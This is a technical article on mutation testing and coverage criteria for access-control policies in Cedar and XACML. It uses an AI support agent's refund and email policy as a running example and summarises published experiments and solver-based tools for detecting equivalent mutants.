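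A flagrant violation can make a weak test. Suppose the tester replaces the two refund denials with one test, a $1,000 refund on a flagged account. The policy correctly denies it. If a mutant removes the limit, the forbid rule still blocks the refund, and if a mutant removes the forbid rule, the limit still blocks it. The refund is also denied if a mutant raises the limit to $500. The new test kills only the mutant that turns the forbid rule into a permit, so three widening mutants now survive and the score falls to 0.7. A denial test is stronger when its request breaks only one requirement, and by as little as possible.

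The original six tests also have gaps that these ten mutants don't expose. They would miss a limit lowered to $40, because the $30 test refund would still go through. Testing a refund of exactly $50 instead would catch that error and every other reduction of the limit. An extra rule that lets the agent export the customer list would also survive, since no test covers an export tool.

### Why a policy needs denial tests

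Tests that expect a permit could not have caught the six widening mutants. A mutant that only widens the policy still permits every request that the original permits, so a test that expects a permit gets one from both versions. Only a request that the original denies can get a different answer, and a test of such a request expects a deny. By the same reasoning, only tests that expect a permit can kill a mutant that only narrows the policy. Either type of test can kill a mutant that does both. Checking only whether an agent completes its tasks amounts to testing permits, so it can miss a lost restriction, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh observe.

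Different widening errors in a Cedar policy require different denial tests. If a permit rule has become too broad, the test must use a request that no rule in the original policy matches, so that only the default blocks it. The $51 refund and the email to an outsider are both such requests. If a forbid rule has disappeared or become too narrow, the test must use a request that a permit rule covers and only that forbid rule blocks, such as the $30 refund on a flagged account. A tester who writes one denial test for each forbid rule will miss every error that makes a permit rule too broad.

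Such errors may become more common as language models write more policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines policies that a model wrote in a single attempt in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. When the requirement was to deny something, 62.5 per cent of the policies were wrong, often because they denied by default but had no rule prohibiting the action. That omission does no harm until another rule permits the action. Leaving out a condition is more clearly dangerous, and the model did this in 60 per cent of the policies that should have depended on ownership and 44 per cent of those that should have depended on status.

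The same paper describes a related error, in which a model turns "the assigned nurse" into a rule for anyone with the nurse role. The policy compiles, and a test with the assigned nurse passes. A test reveals the mistake only if it sends a request from a different nurse and expects a denial.

A denial test also has to trigger the forbidden attempt. If the agent doesn't call the forbidden tool during a test, the policy engine never receives the request, and the test fails the reachability constraint. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, count a restricted pair as covered by a test only if the run leaves explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a recorded refusal. For example, a test might try to get the triage agent to change a passenger's seat directly. If the agent answers without attempting the change, and nothing records a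 refusal or a redirection, the restriction remains untested.

### What the coverage criteria can reveal

Mutation testing requires running every test on every mutant. Judging tests by their coverage takes less computation, because it only requires recording which parts of the policy they exercise. *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) defines several coverage criteria and illustrates them with a shop's policy for customers in the role "blue". One rule denies purchases of liquor or medicine, another denies purchases of more than ten drinks, and a final rule permits everything else.

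Rule coverage requires each rule to fire in at least one test. A purchase of liquor, a purchase of eleven drinks and a purchase of bread would be enough.

Decision coverage requires each target and each condition, taken separately, to be true in one test, false in another and an error in a third. The tester must therefore add a customer with a different role, a purchase of ten or fewer drinks, and requests that cause errors, such as a drinks purchase with no amount stated. A variant of the criterion leaves out the error tests.

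Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, comes from aviation, where the DO-178B standard requires it for the most critical aircraft software. For expressions that join several parts with "and" or "or", it requires tests showing that each part can change the result by itself. For "liquor or medicine", this takes one test with liquor, one with medicine and one with neither. Decision coverage could omit either the liquor test or the medicine test. An expression that joins $n$ parts with "and" needs $n + 1$ tests: one in which every part is true, and $n$ in which exactly one part is false. For "or", the tester swaps true and false. Here too, Xu and colleagues add a test that causes an error, and include a variant of the criterion without that test. Tests that satisfy MC/DC also satisfy decision coverage, and tests that satisfy decision coverage also satisfy rule coverage.

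The three job tests and the $30 refund on a flagged account together fire all four rules in the support agent's policy, so they achieve full rule coverage. They kill six of the ten mutants. The four that survive each make a permit rule too broad: the raised limit, the missing limit, the missing recipient condition and the ticket permit that covers every tool.

For any Cedar policy, a test suite can satisfy rule coverage without killing a mutant that has a broader permit rule. Rule coverage requires only tests that fire rules in the original policy, and no such test can kill this mutant. If the test fires a forbid rule, both the original and the mutant deny the request. If it fires only permit rules, those rules still fire in the mutant, so both versions permit the request.

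XACML allows a few exceptions. In the 2022 paper, Xu and colleagues use the constraints instead of an experiment to rate five sets of tests against each type of error. Rule-coverage tests can never detect a policy target that has become always true, because they all make the original target true and so fail the necessity constraint. They can detect a rule target or condition that has become always true, but only by coincidence. In the sample policy, a mutant might let rule 4 permit everyone off campus instead of only deputies. The test for rule 5 would catch this mutant because it uses an off-campus guest, whom the broader rule 4 now lets in under permit-overrides. In Xu and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the rule-coverage tests killed none of the mutants that made a target or condition always true.

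The next table shows how the five sets of tests did on seven mutants of the sample policy.

| Seeded change | Rule coverage | Decision coverage, no error tests | Decision coverage | MC/DC, no error tests | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy applies to every department | survives | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| Policy no longer applies to IT | survives | survives | survives | killed | killed |
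| Rule 3 denies instead of permitting | killed | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| Rule 3 applies to deputies at any location | survives | killed | killed | killed | killed |
| Rule 5 denies everyone off campus | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Rule 5 no longer covers part-time staff | survives | survives | survives | killed | killed |
| First-applicable replaces permit-overrides | survives | survives | killed | survives | killed |
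| **Mutants killed** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Number of tests** | 6 | 13 | 19 | 15 | 21 |

Decision coverage catches the broader policy target because it includes a request from a department that is neither HR nor IT. MC/DC also catches the two mutants that drop one of several alternatives, because it tests each alternative separately. For example, one of its tests uses a part-time employee off campus, whereas the other criteria need only a guest to trigger rule 5.

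Only tests that trigger an evaluation error catch the change of combining algorithm. In this policy, the permit rules come before the deny rules, so first-applicable and permit-overrides give the same answer as long as every rule evaluates without error. They differ when a request contains an attribute of the wrong type, and then only in the type of error they report. For an agent, a comparable test would be a refund call that omits the account's status. The forbid rule might not block that call if the engine skips rules it cannot evaluate.

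One mutant, which broadens rule 5 from guests and part-time staff to everyone off campus, survived all five sets. The tests include a request from an off-campus intern, which meets the necessity constraint because the broader rule 5 fires and the original does not. But rule 6 denies off-campus interns anyway, so the final answer stays the same. The same happens with a contractor. To kill the mutant, a test needs someone in HR or IT who is off campus, is neither a director nor a deputy, and belongs to none of the four job classes in rules 5 and 6, such as a full-time clerk working from home.

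The original policy returns "not applicable" for the clerk's request, XACML's response when no rule covers a request, and the mutant returns "deny". The difference affects the clerk only if the enforcement point allows requests the policy doesn't cover, in which case the mutant blocks a legitimate user. If the enforcement point refuses everything except an explicit permit, the clerk gets no access under either policy.

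MC/DC helps most when one rule has several requirements, as is common in agent policies. Suppose the support agent may send email only if the recipient is a customer and the message has no attachment. A single denial test, an email to an outsider with an attachment, completes decision coverage of this condition, apart from errors. If someone deletes either requirement, the other still blocks that email, so both deletions survive. MC/DC requires two denial tests, an email to an outsider without an attachment and an email to a customer with one, which together catch both deletions.

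MC/DC works within a single target or condition, so another rule can mask the result. For example, a tester could use a $51 refund on a flagged account to make the refund limit false, but the forbid rule would hide any error in the limit. For this reason, the 2022 analysis rates MC/DC as only conditionally able to detect most types of error.

Permit/deny pair coverage, another criterion from the 2018 paper, partly addresses this problem. For each pair of one permit rule and one deny rule, it requires a test that fires both, if a request can do so. For the support agent, the test must therefore use a refund of $50 or less on a flagged account instead of the $80 refund, so it catches the deletion of the forbid rule. The criterion does not help detect permit rules that are too broad, because all the tests it requires fire rules.

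None of these criteria determines which numbers to test. They treat `amount <= 50` as a single condition that must be true in one test and false in another. Apart from error tests, refunds of $30 and $1,000 on an ordinary account satisfy both decision coverage and MC/DC for that condition, but the policy gives the same answers for both refunds if the limit rises to $500. Testing a refund of $51 catches any increase in the limit, and testing a refund of $50 catches any decrease.

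## Is a surviving mutant always a gap in the tests?

A mutant survives either because the tests lack a request that would expose it or because no such request exists. In the first case, the tester should write the missing test. In the second, the mutant is equivalent to the original policy, but it is still worth finding out why the change made no difference, because the reason is sometimes a mistake in that policy.

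### A rule that permits nothing new

Suppose someone adds a fifth rule to the support agent's policy:

```
permit(refund)      when { amount <= 20 };
```

The agent can already refund up to $50, so this rule permits nothing new. Deleting it gives an eleventh mutant, which makes the same decision as the original policy on every request. The six tests still kill the other ten mutants. The kill ratio is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91, while the mutation score stays at 10/10.

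The formula for killing a mutant with a changed permit rule confirms that no test can help. The request would have to match the deleted rule, but no other permit rule and no forbid rule:

$$(\text{amount} \le 20)\ \wedge\ \neg(\text{amount} \le 50)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{flagged}$$

Xu and colleagues define an XACML mutant as equivalent if no request can satisfy its three constraints. This happens, for example, when the constraints require an amount to be both at most 20 and more than 50.

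A mutation tool might also turn the new rule into a forbid rule, which would stop the agent from refunding $20 or less. The six tests miss this error because their smallest refund is $30. A test with a $20 refund on an ordinary account would catch it. The two mutants of this line survive for different reasons, so a tester who dismissed both because the line is redundant would overlook a missing test.

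### What redundant rules reveal

The extra refund rule might be a harmless leftover, or someone might have tried to lower the limit to $20 by adding a rule instead of editing the old one. That attempt would have failed because a stricter permit rule in Cedar doesn't restrict a looser one, so the agent can still refund $50. Anyone who just excludes the equivalent mutant and reports a perfect score will miss this possible mistake.

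Even a leftover rule can cause trouble. If the company later lowers the main limit to $10, the forgotten rule will still permit refunds up to $20. The extra rule can also hide other errors. Suppose the tester had used a $15 refund to check that the agent can do its job. This test would catch the deletion of the refund rule in the four-rule policy but not in the five-rule policy, where the extra rule still permits the refund.

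Martin and Xie found redundancy in a real policy set from Fedora. Their test generator, which looks for requests whose answers change when a rule changes, produced no test for one rule. The set contained two identical single-rule policies, so removing the rule from one had no effect. They also note that flipping a rule's effect should never give an equivalent mutant unless the rule is unreachable, which they call "a strong indication of an error".

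AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that looks for such rules directly. It reports permit rules that have no effect because another permit rule already covers all their requests, their conditions contradict each other, or forbid rules block everything they permit. The extra refund rule is an example of the first case. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates the other two with refund rules for agents. One rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but a forbid rule blocks all refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers.

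Deleting either of these permit rules gives an equivalent mutant, yet each policy denies refunds that someone meant to allow. A test that expects a Gold customer to receive a $50 refund would fail on the original policy and reveal the mistake. Without such a test, the remaining tests could all pass and the mutation score could still be perfect.

Some equivalent mutants reveal nothing of interest, such as one that replaces "below 1,000" with "at most 999" for whole-dollar refunds. Others result from deliberate caution. Suppose the support agent's policy forbids exporting the customer list, although no rule permits exports. Deleting the forbid rule changes no answer today, but the rule would matter if someone added a permit rule covering every tool. To test this safeguard, the tester can add such a permit rule to a copy of the policy and check that the copy still denies exports. That check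 would fail if the forbid rule were deleted.

### Why a solver can recognise equivalent policies

For ordinary programs, no procedure can always tell whether a mutant is equivalent. Given any program that prints nothing, we can write a second program that runs the first and then prints 1, and a mutant of the second that prints 2 instead. If the first program stops, the second program and its mutant print different numbers. If the first program runs forever, neither the second program nor its mutant prints anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A procedure that could always tell whether a mutant is equivalent could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

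A policy language can avoid this problem by leaving out the features that cause it. Cedar has no loops, and its rules cannot store or change anything, so every evaluation ends. The possible requests are still far too many to try one by one, because an argument may contain any text. An analysis tool instead translates both policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver such as Z3, which either finds values that satisfy the formulas or proves that none exist. With $P$ and $P'$ again standing for the requests that the original and the mutant permit, the solver looks for a request

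$$c \in (P' \setminus P) \cup (P \setminus P').$$

For the mutant that raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, a solution is a refund of more than $50 and at most $500 on an ordinary account. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the mutant is equivalent to the original policy.

The solver may return any solution, such as a $317 refund, which kills this mutant but would not detect a limit of $100. A tester who wants to keep the request as a test can add a constraint that asks for the smallest amount.

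Groups are harder to translate than amounts. A Cedar rule may depend on whether a course belongs to a category, and categories may belong to other categories. A solver with no information about the real categories might produce one that contains itself. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains that Cedar's tools rule out such loops only for the items that the policies can refer to, because a constraint on every possible item could leave the solver without an answer. A further step repairs any remaining loops and turns the solution into an ordinary request. In Torlak's example, the solver finds a course called "Lean 101" that a policy lets users take, but it also makes the category "All" its own ancestor. The repair removes that link and keeps the course.

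A request found by the solver can be used directly as a test input. Sample code from the Cedar project (2025) sends one to the ordinary policy engine and checks the answer.

AWS's tool compares two policies and returns one of four results, which match the types of mutant. The new policy may be equivalent to the old one, more permissive (widening), less permissive (narrowing), or incomparable (widening in some places and narrowing in others). In one example, a developer splits a rule for a photo-sharing service into three. The original lets people view their own photos and any public image file. The new version has a separate forbid rule for private files, and the tool reports that this version is less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the developer instead attaches the exception for private files to the rule for public images, the tool proves that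 the new version is equivalent to the original.

People can also misjudge whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. AWS describes a rule that lets an agent apply bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The rule looks stricter because it has more conditions, but it now permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items. The tool reports the new version as more permissive.

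### What the tools cover

Martin and Xie tried to identify equivalent mutants automatically in 2007. They compared 906 mutants of eleven XACML policies with the originals using Margrave, an analyser that searches for requests on which two policies differ. Margrave flagged less than 1 per cent of the mutants as possibly equivalent, and all of these had a changed combining algorithm. The analysis took about 45 minutes, or three seconds per mutant, which was slower than running the tests.

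Margrave's lack of support for conditions and some of the combining algorithms was a bigger problem than its speed. If it found a difference, the mutant was certainly not equivalent, but if it found none, the mutant might still differ in a feature that Margrave could not analyse. Martin and Xie therefore couldn't fully explain why mutants survived. The tests killed fewer than 11 per cent of the mutants with changed combining algorithms, and Martin and Xie couldn't tell whether these mutants were hard to kill or often equivalent.

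Amazon has since built a solver-based tool, Zelkova, for the policies that control access to its cloud services. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) report that it handles text patterns with wildcards, ranges of internet addresses, whole-number comparisons, dates, and yes-or-no conditions. Wildcards cause the most difficulty. Two widely used solvers could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, although the answer is no, so the team wrote an additional solver for such patterns. Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it cannot handle or if the solvers run out of time.

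According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete. If it proves that two policies are equivalent, they are, but a difference it reports may not correspond to any real request. A tester who relied on Zelkova alone could therefore leave some equivalent mutants in the denominator of the mutation score and look for tests that cannot exist. Margrave had the opposite weakness in the 2007 experiment.

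Access to a cloud service may also depend on several policies at once. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role in one account that wants to read photos stored in another. The request is permitted because the photo store's policy grants access to the first account as a whole, and a policy within that account passes the permission on to the role. Someone who analysed only the photo store's policy would conclude that the role has no access, because that policy never names it. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how permissions pass from one policy to another, and it answers 99 per cent of questions within 349 milliseconds.

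Deleting a statement from one policy may change what that policy permits without changing any final decision, because another policy denies the same requests. A tester who checks each policy separately would take this mutant as evidence of a missing test, even though it is equivalent to the original when the policies are applied together.

Cedar's tools are the most relevant to agents because AgentCore uses Cedar. They cover every feature of Cedar 4.4, and Torlak gives computer-checked proofs that the analysis is sound and complete if the solver works correctly. A demonstration tool took about 23 seconds on a four-core computer to answer 1,527 questions about eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers. In three of the eight, it found rules that were redundant or that another rule made pointless.

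Cedar's command-line tool needs a schema that describes the possible requests, and it ignores policy templates, which are rules with blanks to fill in later. Each run covers only one action, one type of user and one type of resource, so checking an agent's whole policy takes at least one run per tool. Torlak's proofs apply only to Cedar, not to Dogwood rules that depend on earlier events.

Conditions that call outside code remain a problem for any such analysis. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for CEL, a language for writing short conditions. The verifier reports "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function it has no definition for. An agent policy that called another program to check whether an email contained private data would pose the same difficulty.

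For a policy written entirely in Cedar, however, a tester no longer has a good reason to report only the kill ratio. The solver can identify the equivalent mutants, so the tester can calculate the mutation score. The solver can't identify them for tests that run a whole agent, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh's do, because the language model's choices are outside the policy.

AgentCore can also catch redundant rules before anyone seeds an error. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service analyses each new rule together with all the existing ones, and a strict mode rejects the rule if the analysis finds any problem. Redundancy is one of the problems the analysis can detect, so strict mode should reject the extra refund rule when someone tries to add it.

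### Does a solver make mutation testing unnecessary?

A solver can consider every possible request, so it is better than a handful of tests at detecting unwanted changes to a policy that people have already approved. Using it to compare each new version of the support agent's policy with the approved one would reveal all ten non-equivalent mutants without any tests. It would also reveal a limit lowered to $40, which the six tests miss.

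AWS offers checks of this kind for its cloud policies. *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three, which test whether an updated policy grants any new access, whether a policy grants some specified access, and whether it opens a resource to the public. In one AWS example, the first check fails because the updated policy drops a condition. A mutation tool would introduce the same error, wider access, by making the condition always true.

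Comparing a policy with its approved version shows only whether the two differ, and the approved version may be wrong. If its author typed a refund limit of $500 instead of $50, every later version with the same limit would pass the comparison. A test that expects a $51 refund to be denied would fail immediately, because its expected answer comes from the company's requirement, not from an earlier version of the policy.

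The solver can also check a policy against stated properties, such as "the agent never refunds more than $50". In Zelkova, users write each property as another policy that sets an upper or lower bound on what the real one permits. Backes and colleagues describe a university that wants files to be readable only from its own network. The bound permits reading from that network, along with every action other than reading, because the property only concerns reading. A policy that lets strangers overwrite the files could therefore satisfy the property.

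Mutants can expose such omissions in a set of properties, just as they expose missing tests. A property kills a mutant if it holds for the original policy and fails for the mutant. The table shows how three sets of properties, worked out by hand, perform on the support agent's ten mutants.

| Properties | Mutants killed | Mutants that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $50; no refund on a flagged account | 5 | The dropped recipient condition and all four narrowing mutants |
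| The same two, and no email to anyone but customers | 6 | All four narrowing mutants |
| The same three, and the agent can read every ticket, email every customer and make every refund up to $50 on an ordinary account | 10 | None |

The first set covers the most obvious financial risks, and the solver would confirm both properties for every possible request. But the agent could still lose its restriction on email without violating either property, because neither covers email. Martin and Xie note that properties are often unavailable in practice because someone has to write them in a formal language, so gaps like this one are likely.

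Even the last set has a gap that the ten mutants don't expose. If a new rule let the agent export the customer list, the policy would still satisfy all six properties, since none of them mentions exports. A seventh property, that the agent can use only the three listed tools, closes this gap. Together, the seven properties determine the answer to every request, so any non-equivalent mutant must violate at least one.

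At that point, the properties amount to a second copy of the policy. Writing the rules twice helps catch slips, because the same typo is unlikely to occur in both copies. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding. An author who believes the agent may refund $50 on any account, when new customers have a lower limit, will probably make the same mistake in both copies.

The solver's conclusions also depend on how accurately its model represents the real policy engine. Barnett and colleagues checked their model with about 1,500 tests, covering the ways different types of policy can combine to allow or deny a request. The model and the engine agreed on every test. A separate program they wrote from AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, so AWS corrected the documentation.

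## What have experiments on conventional access-control policies found?

Researchers have run most mutation experiments on policies for document archives, libraries, hospitals and universities. The results give some idea of what to expect from an ordinary set of tests, but they vary widely between policies.

### Eleven policies and three sets of requests

Martin and Xie tried their eleven operators on eleven XACML policies. Five were examples from earlier research, five came from Fedora, and one, called "conference", came from another research project. The largest had 15 rules.

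For each policy they compared three sets of requests. The first contained 50 random requests. A program generated each request by including each attribute value in the policy with a probability of one half. To make the second set, a program went through these 50 requests in turn and kept only those that increased coverage, which left fewer than four on average.

A tool called Cirg generated the third set. It flipped the effect of one rule at a time and used Margrave, the policy analyser, to find a request for which the original and changed policies gave different decisions. This produced at most one request per rule and an average of between five and six per policy. The table gives the kill ratio for each set, with the number of requests in parentheses.

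| Policy | Rules | Mutants | Random (50 each) | Selected for coverage | Generated by Cirg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codeA | 2 | 64 | 50.0% | 31.3% (2) | 45.3% (2) |
| codeB | 3 | 92 | 50.0% | 35.9% (3) | 45.7% (3) |
| codeC | 4 | 112 | 51.8% | 44.6% (6) | 47.3% (4) |
| codeD | 5 | 148 | 43.9% | 37.2% (6) | 46.6% (5) |
| simple-policy | 2 | 32 | 62.5% | 43.8% (4) | 53.1% (2) |
| conference | 15 | 82 | 0% | 0% (0) | 96.3% (15) |
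| default-2 | 13 | 157 | 19.7% | 6.4% (6) | 54.1% (13) |
| mod-fedora | 13 | 157 | 25.5% | 22.3% (7) | 52.2% (11) |
| demo-5 | 3 | 23 | 78.3% | 73.9% (3) | 82.6% (3) |
| demo-11 | 3 | 22 | 77.3% | 72.7% (2) | 72.7% (2) |
| demo-26 | 2 | 17 | 58.8% | 52.9% (1) | 52.9% (2) |

The average kill ratios were 47.07 per cent for the random requests, 38.27 per cent for the selected ones and 59.00 per cent for the generated ones. These averages give a policy with 17 mutants the same weight as one with 157. If all 906 mutants count equally, the figures fall to 37, 29 and 55 per cent.

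Much of Cirg's lead comes from the conference policy, where the random requests reached no rules and so killed no mutants. Without that policy, the random requests killed an average of 51.8 per cent of mutants and Cirg's killed 55.3 per cent, and the random requests killed more on six of the eleven policies. But they needed 50 requests per policy, while Cirg never needed more than 15, which matters when a person has to check every answer. Cirg also had an advantage because flipping a rule's effect is one of the eleven mutation operators, so its requests were bound to do well on the mutants that operator produces.

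### High coverage with a low kill ratio

For the policy default-2, coverage was a misleading guide to how many mutants a set of requests would kill. Cirg's 13 requests covered every rule but killed only 85 of the 157 mutants (54.14 per cent). The random requests covered 12 of the 13 rules and killed 31 mutants (20 per cent). The six requests selected from them had the same coverage but killed only 10 (6 per cent).

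Condition coverage, the share of conditions' possible true and false outcomes that the tests produce, was no better a guide to how many mutants the tests would kill. On default-2 it was 75 per cent for the random requests and 50 per cent for Cirg's, which killed far more mutants. Cirg's figure was lower because its requests produced only one outcome for each condition, so they could not catch a mutant that fixed the condition at that outcome.

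Martin and Xie still found a relationship between coverage and mutant kills. They compare rule coverage to statement coverage in ordinary programs, where low coverage shows that the tests are deficient but high coverage doesn't show that they are good.

The kill ratio also depended on the kind of error. It was at least 90 per cent for five of the operators, including the one that flips a rule's effect and the one that makes a condition always false, but less than 11 per cent for changes to the combining algorithms. A different algorithm changes the answer only when rules or policies interact, for example when a request matches both a permit rule and a deny rule, and none of the three methods searched for such requests.

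All these figures are kill ratios, and Margrave could not determine how many surviving mutants were equivalent. Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues later applied the same operators to demo-5, demo-11 and demo-26 in *Automatic XACML requests generation for policy testing* and got the same numbers of mutants. One of their methods killed all 23 mutants of demo-5 and all 22 of demo-11. If the two teams used the same versions of the policies, none of these mutants is equivalent. Cirg's results of 82.6 per cent for demo-5 and 72.7 per cent for demo-11 are then true mutation scores, and the four and six surviving mutants reveal real gaps in its tests.

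On demo-26, the same method eventually killed 16 of the 17 mutants, whereas Cirg's requests had left eight alive. At most one of the 17 is therefore equivalent. No such check exists for default-2 or the other large policies, so their number of equivalent mutants remains uncertain.

### Why more requests may not help

Bertolino and colleagues compared two ways of generating requests for 14 policies with two to six rules each. In the simpler method, each request has one subject, one resource, one action and one environment value, taken from the policy or chosen at random. The method covers all pairs of values first, then all triples, then all combinations of four. The other method, Incremental XPT, also varies the structure of the request, so a single request may name several subjects or resources. It produces up to 729 requests with different structures.

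The difference was greatest on a health-care policy called "dashboard". With 60 requests each, the simpler method killed one of 34 mutants and Incremental XPT killed 19. The simpler method cannot detect an error in a rule that depends on two values of the same kind, because none of its requests contains two. Similarly, if the support agent can send one email to several people, tests with a single recipient won't show what happens when it writes to a customer and copies in an outsider.

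Variety in structure did not always help. On a policy for creating documents, when each method used only 12 requests, the simpler method killed 75 per cent of the mutants and Incremental XPT killed 45 per cent. When Bertolino and colleagues ran all 729 requests, Incremental XPT killed 80 per cent on that policy. On the dashboard policy it still killed 19 of 34 mutants, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the other 15 are equivalent.

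The number of tests was a poor indicator of how well they detected faults. On one university policy, the simpler method's first two requests killed half of the mutants, and the next 78 killed no others. Reporting only that all 80 tests passed would mislead readers about how thoroughly that policy had been tested.

### Scores for stronger coverage criteria

Xu and colleagues (2022) collected the mutation scores that earlier experiments reported for tests satisfying rule coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. They also cited later work that found much lower scores for some policies.

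| Criterion | Scores in earlier experiments | Lowest score found later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 50–63.6% | 26% |
| Decision coverage | 62.5–96.6% | 50% |
| MC/DC | 97.7–100% | 50% |

The strong MC/DC results in the first column are accurate for the policies in that experiment, but they don't hold for every policy. Researchers later found policies on which MC/DC tests missed half of the non-equivalent mutants. Other rules in a policy can hide the errors that these tests are meant to catch, as the flagged account did for the $51 refund.

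Xu and colleagues also list ranges for other test generators. The lowest is 30 to 60 per cent, for Cirg, and the highest is 75 to 96 per cent, for X-CREATE, the tool that runs Bertolino and colleagues' methods. Both ranges depend heavily on which experiment they come from, so they shouldn't be used to rank the tools. Cirg reached 96 per cent on the conference policy in 2007, and one of the X-CREATE methods killed only 3 per cent of the mutants on dashboard.

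### Tests generated with and without the policy

A tester can generate requests from the rules or ignore the rules and combine the available users, actions and circumstances. In 2008, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, in *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, compared these approaches on four policies that were larger than most of the XACML examples:

| System | Rules | Roles | Permissions | Contexts | Possible requests |
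|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 41 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 280 |
| Hospital | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 450 |
| Meetings | 106 | 8 | 18 | 3 | 432 |
| Auctions | 130 | 8 | 23 | 4 | 736 |

Each request in these systems consists of a role, a permission and a context, such as a borrower returning a book on a maintenance day. The team generated some requests without using the policy, by covering every pair of values. They generated others from the policy, taking one rule at a time and choosing whether the request's role, permission and context should each match the rule or differ from it, which gave eight methods. For a rule about borrowers returning books on maintenance days, the method that changes only the context might produce a borrower returning a book on a working day.

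Pretschner and colleagues compared each method with the same number of random requests and repeated the procedure thirty times. The mutation operators changed a rule's type, role, activity or context, or added a new rule. Le Traon, Mouelhi and Baudry had defined most of these operators in 2007 for judging access-control tests. The operators create few equivalent mutants, and these are easy to find, so the team could remove them and the results are mutation scores rather than kill ratios.

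The next table shows how the methods ranked. The last three columns give the number of systems on which each method scored better than, the same as, or worse than random requests.

| Role | Permission | Context | Average share of possible requests | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Matches | 17% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Matches | Matches | Differs | 35% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
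| Matches | Differs | Matches | 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches | Differs | Differs | 71% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Differs | Matches | Matches | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Differs | Matches | Differs | 78% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Differs | Differs | Matches | 91% | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Differs | Differs | Differs | 88% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy not used | | | 29% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Generating requests without using the policy was no better than choosing them at random. The most efficient method used requests that matched a rule in every respect. It produced one test per rule and beat random requests on three of the four systems. The result for the method that used 91 per cent of the possible requests is not very informative, because on three systems it ran all of them or all but one, and a random set of that size is practically identical.

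Pretschner and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of the policy mattered so much. The default applies to every request that no rule covers, so they had expected all requests to be about equally likely to reveal an error. They suspected that their use of mutants had caused the result and planned to examine the mutation operators more closely.

Their suspicion seems right. Most of the operators alter an existing rule, and a request that matches the rule usually reaches the alteration. Suppose a library lets teachers reserve books, and a mutant gives this permission to secretaries instead. A test in which a teacher reserves a book kills the mutant because the teacher has lost the permission, even if no test checks whether secretaries have gained it. A test suite with one test per rule can therefore score well while leaving most of the default untested. Only the operator that adds a rule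 can change a default answer without also altering an existing rule.

One role in the hospital policy appears in none of its rules. The test generator used this role, but the mutation program used only names that occur in the rules, so no mutant gave the role any access. The mutation score therefore didn't show whether the tests would catch access wrongly given to that role. The same would happen with an agent or tool that a company has registered but not yet mentioned in its policy.

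Pretschner and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could run every possible request because there are so few. This is no longer possible when a policy depends on amounts, file paths or the text of a command.

### Turning functional tests into security tests

The requests in the 2008 experiment went to the policies, not to working applications, which take more preparation to test. In Pretschner and colleagues' example, the test must log a student in, create a book, have the student borrow it and set the date to a maintenance day before the student can try to return the book. The test passes if the application raises a security exception.

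A functional test, which checks that the application works, already contains most of these steps. But it normally passes when the action succeeds, so it cannot catch a mutant that only makes the policy more permissive. To catch one, somebody has to change the test's circumstances and expected result. *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* describes a way to adapt such tests automatically for Java programs that leave access decisions to a separate policy engine. The method mutates the policy and analyses the tests as they run. The paper reports encouraging results from three case studies, partly in comparison with adapting the tests by hand, which is tedious and error-prone.

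Agent developers could similarly start from their existing task-completion tests. For example, a test that refunds an ordinary customer already sets up an account, a ticket and a payment. Developers can turn it into one of the denial tests for the support agent's policy by flagging the account and changing the expected result to a denial.

### How mutants exposed a gap in a checker

Mutants can also test an automatic checker. Habib and colleagues did this in 2026 with TEXT2NGAC, which uses language models to turn written policy sentences into an NGAC graph and a separate program to look for mistakes in the graph. They used four sets of requirements with 725 policy sentences in total. Two sets came from iTrust (medical records), one from CyberChair (conference management) and one from an IBM course-registration system. The graphs had between 135 and 969 links.

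Habib and colleagues used eight operators to introduce errors such as deleting a grant, adding one between an unrelated role and resource, reversing a grant's direction or removing the response from an obligation. They made up to 30 mutants per operator for each graph. Some attempts were impossible or changed nothing. For example, CyberChair's graph had no denials for a new grant to contradict. The final set contained 918 mutants. The checker detected a mutant if one of its measures, such as the number of contradictions, changed in the expected direction.

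At first the checker detected 855 mutants, or 93.1 per cent. Of the 63 it missed, 60 were added grants, and on two of the graphs it missed every added grant.

The checker derived its tests from the sentences in the requirements. No sentence described an added grant, so no test covered it. Anyone who writes tests by going through the rules one by one will also lack a test for a rule that shouldn't be there, such as the support agent's extra permission to export the customer list.

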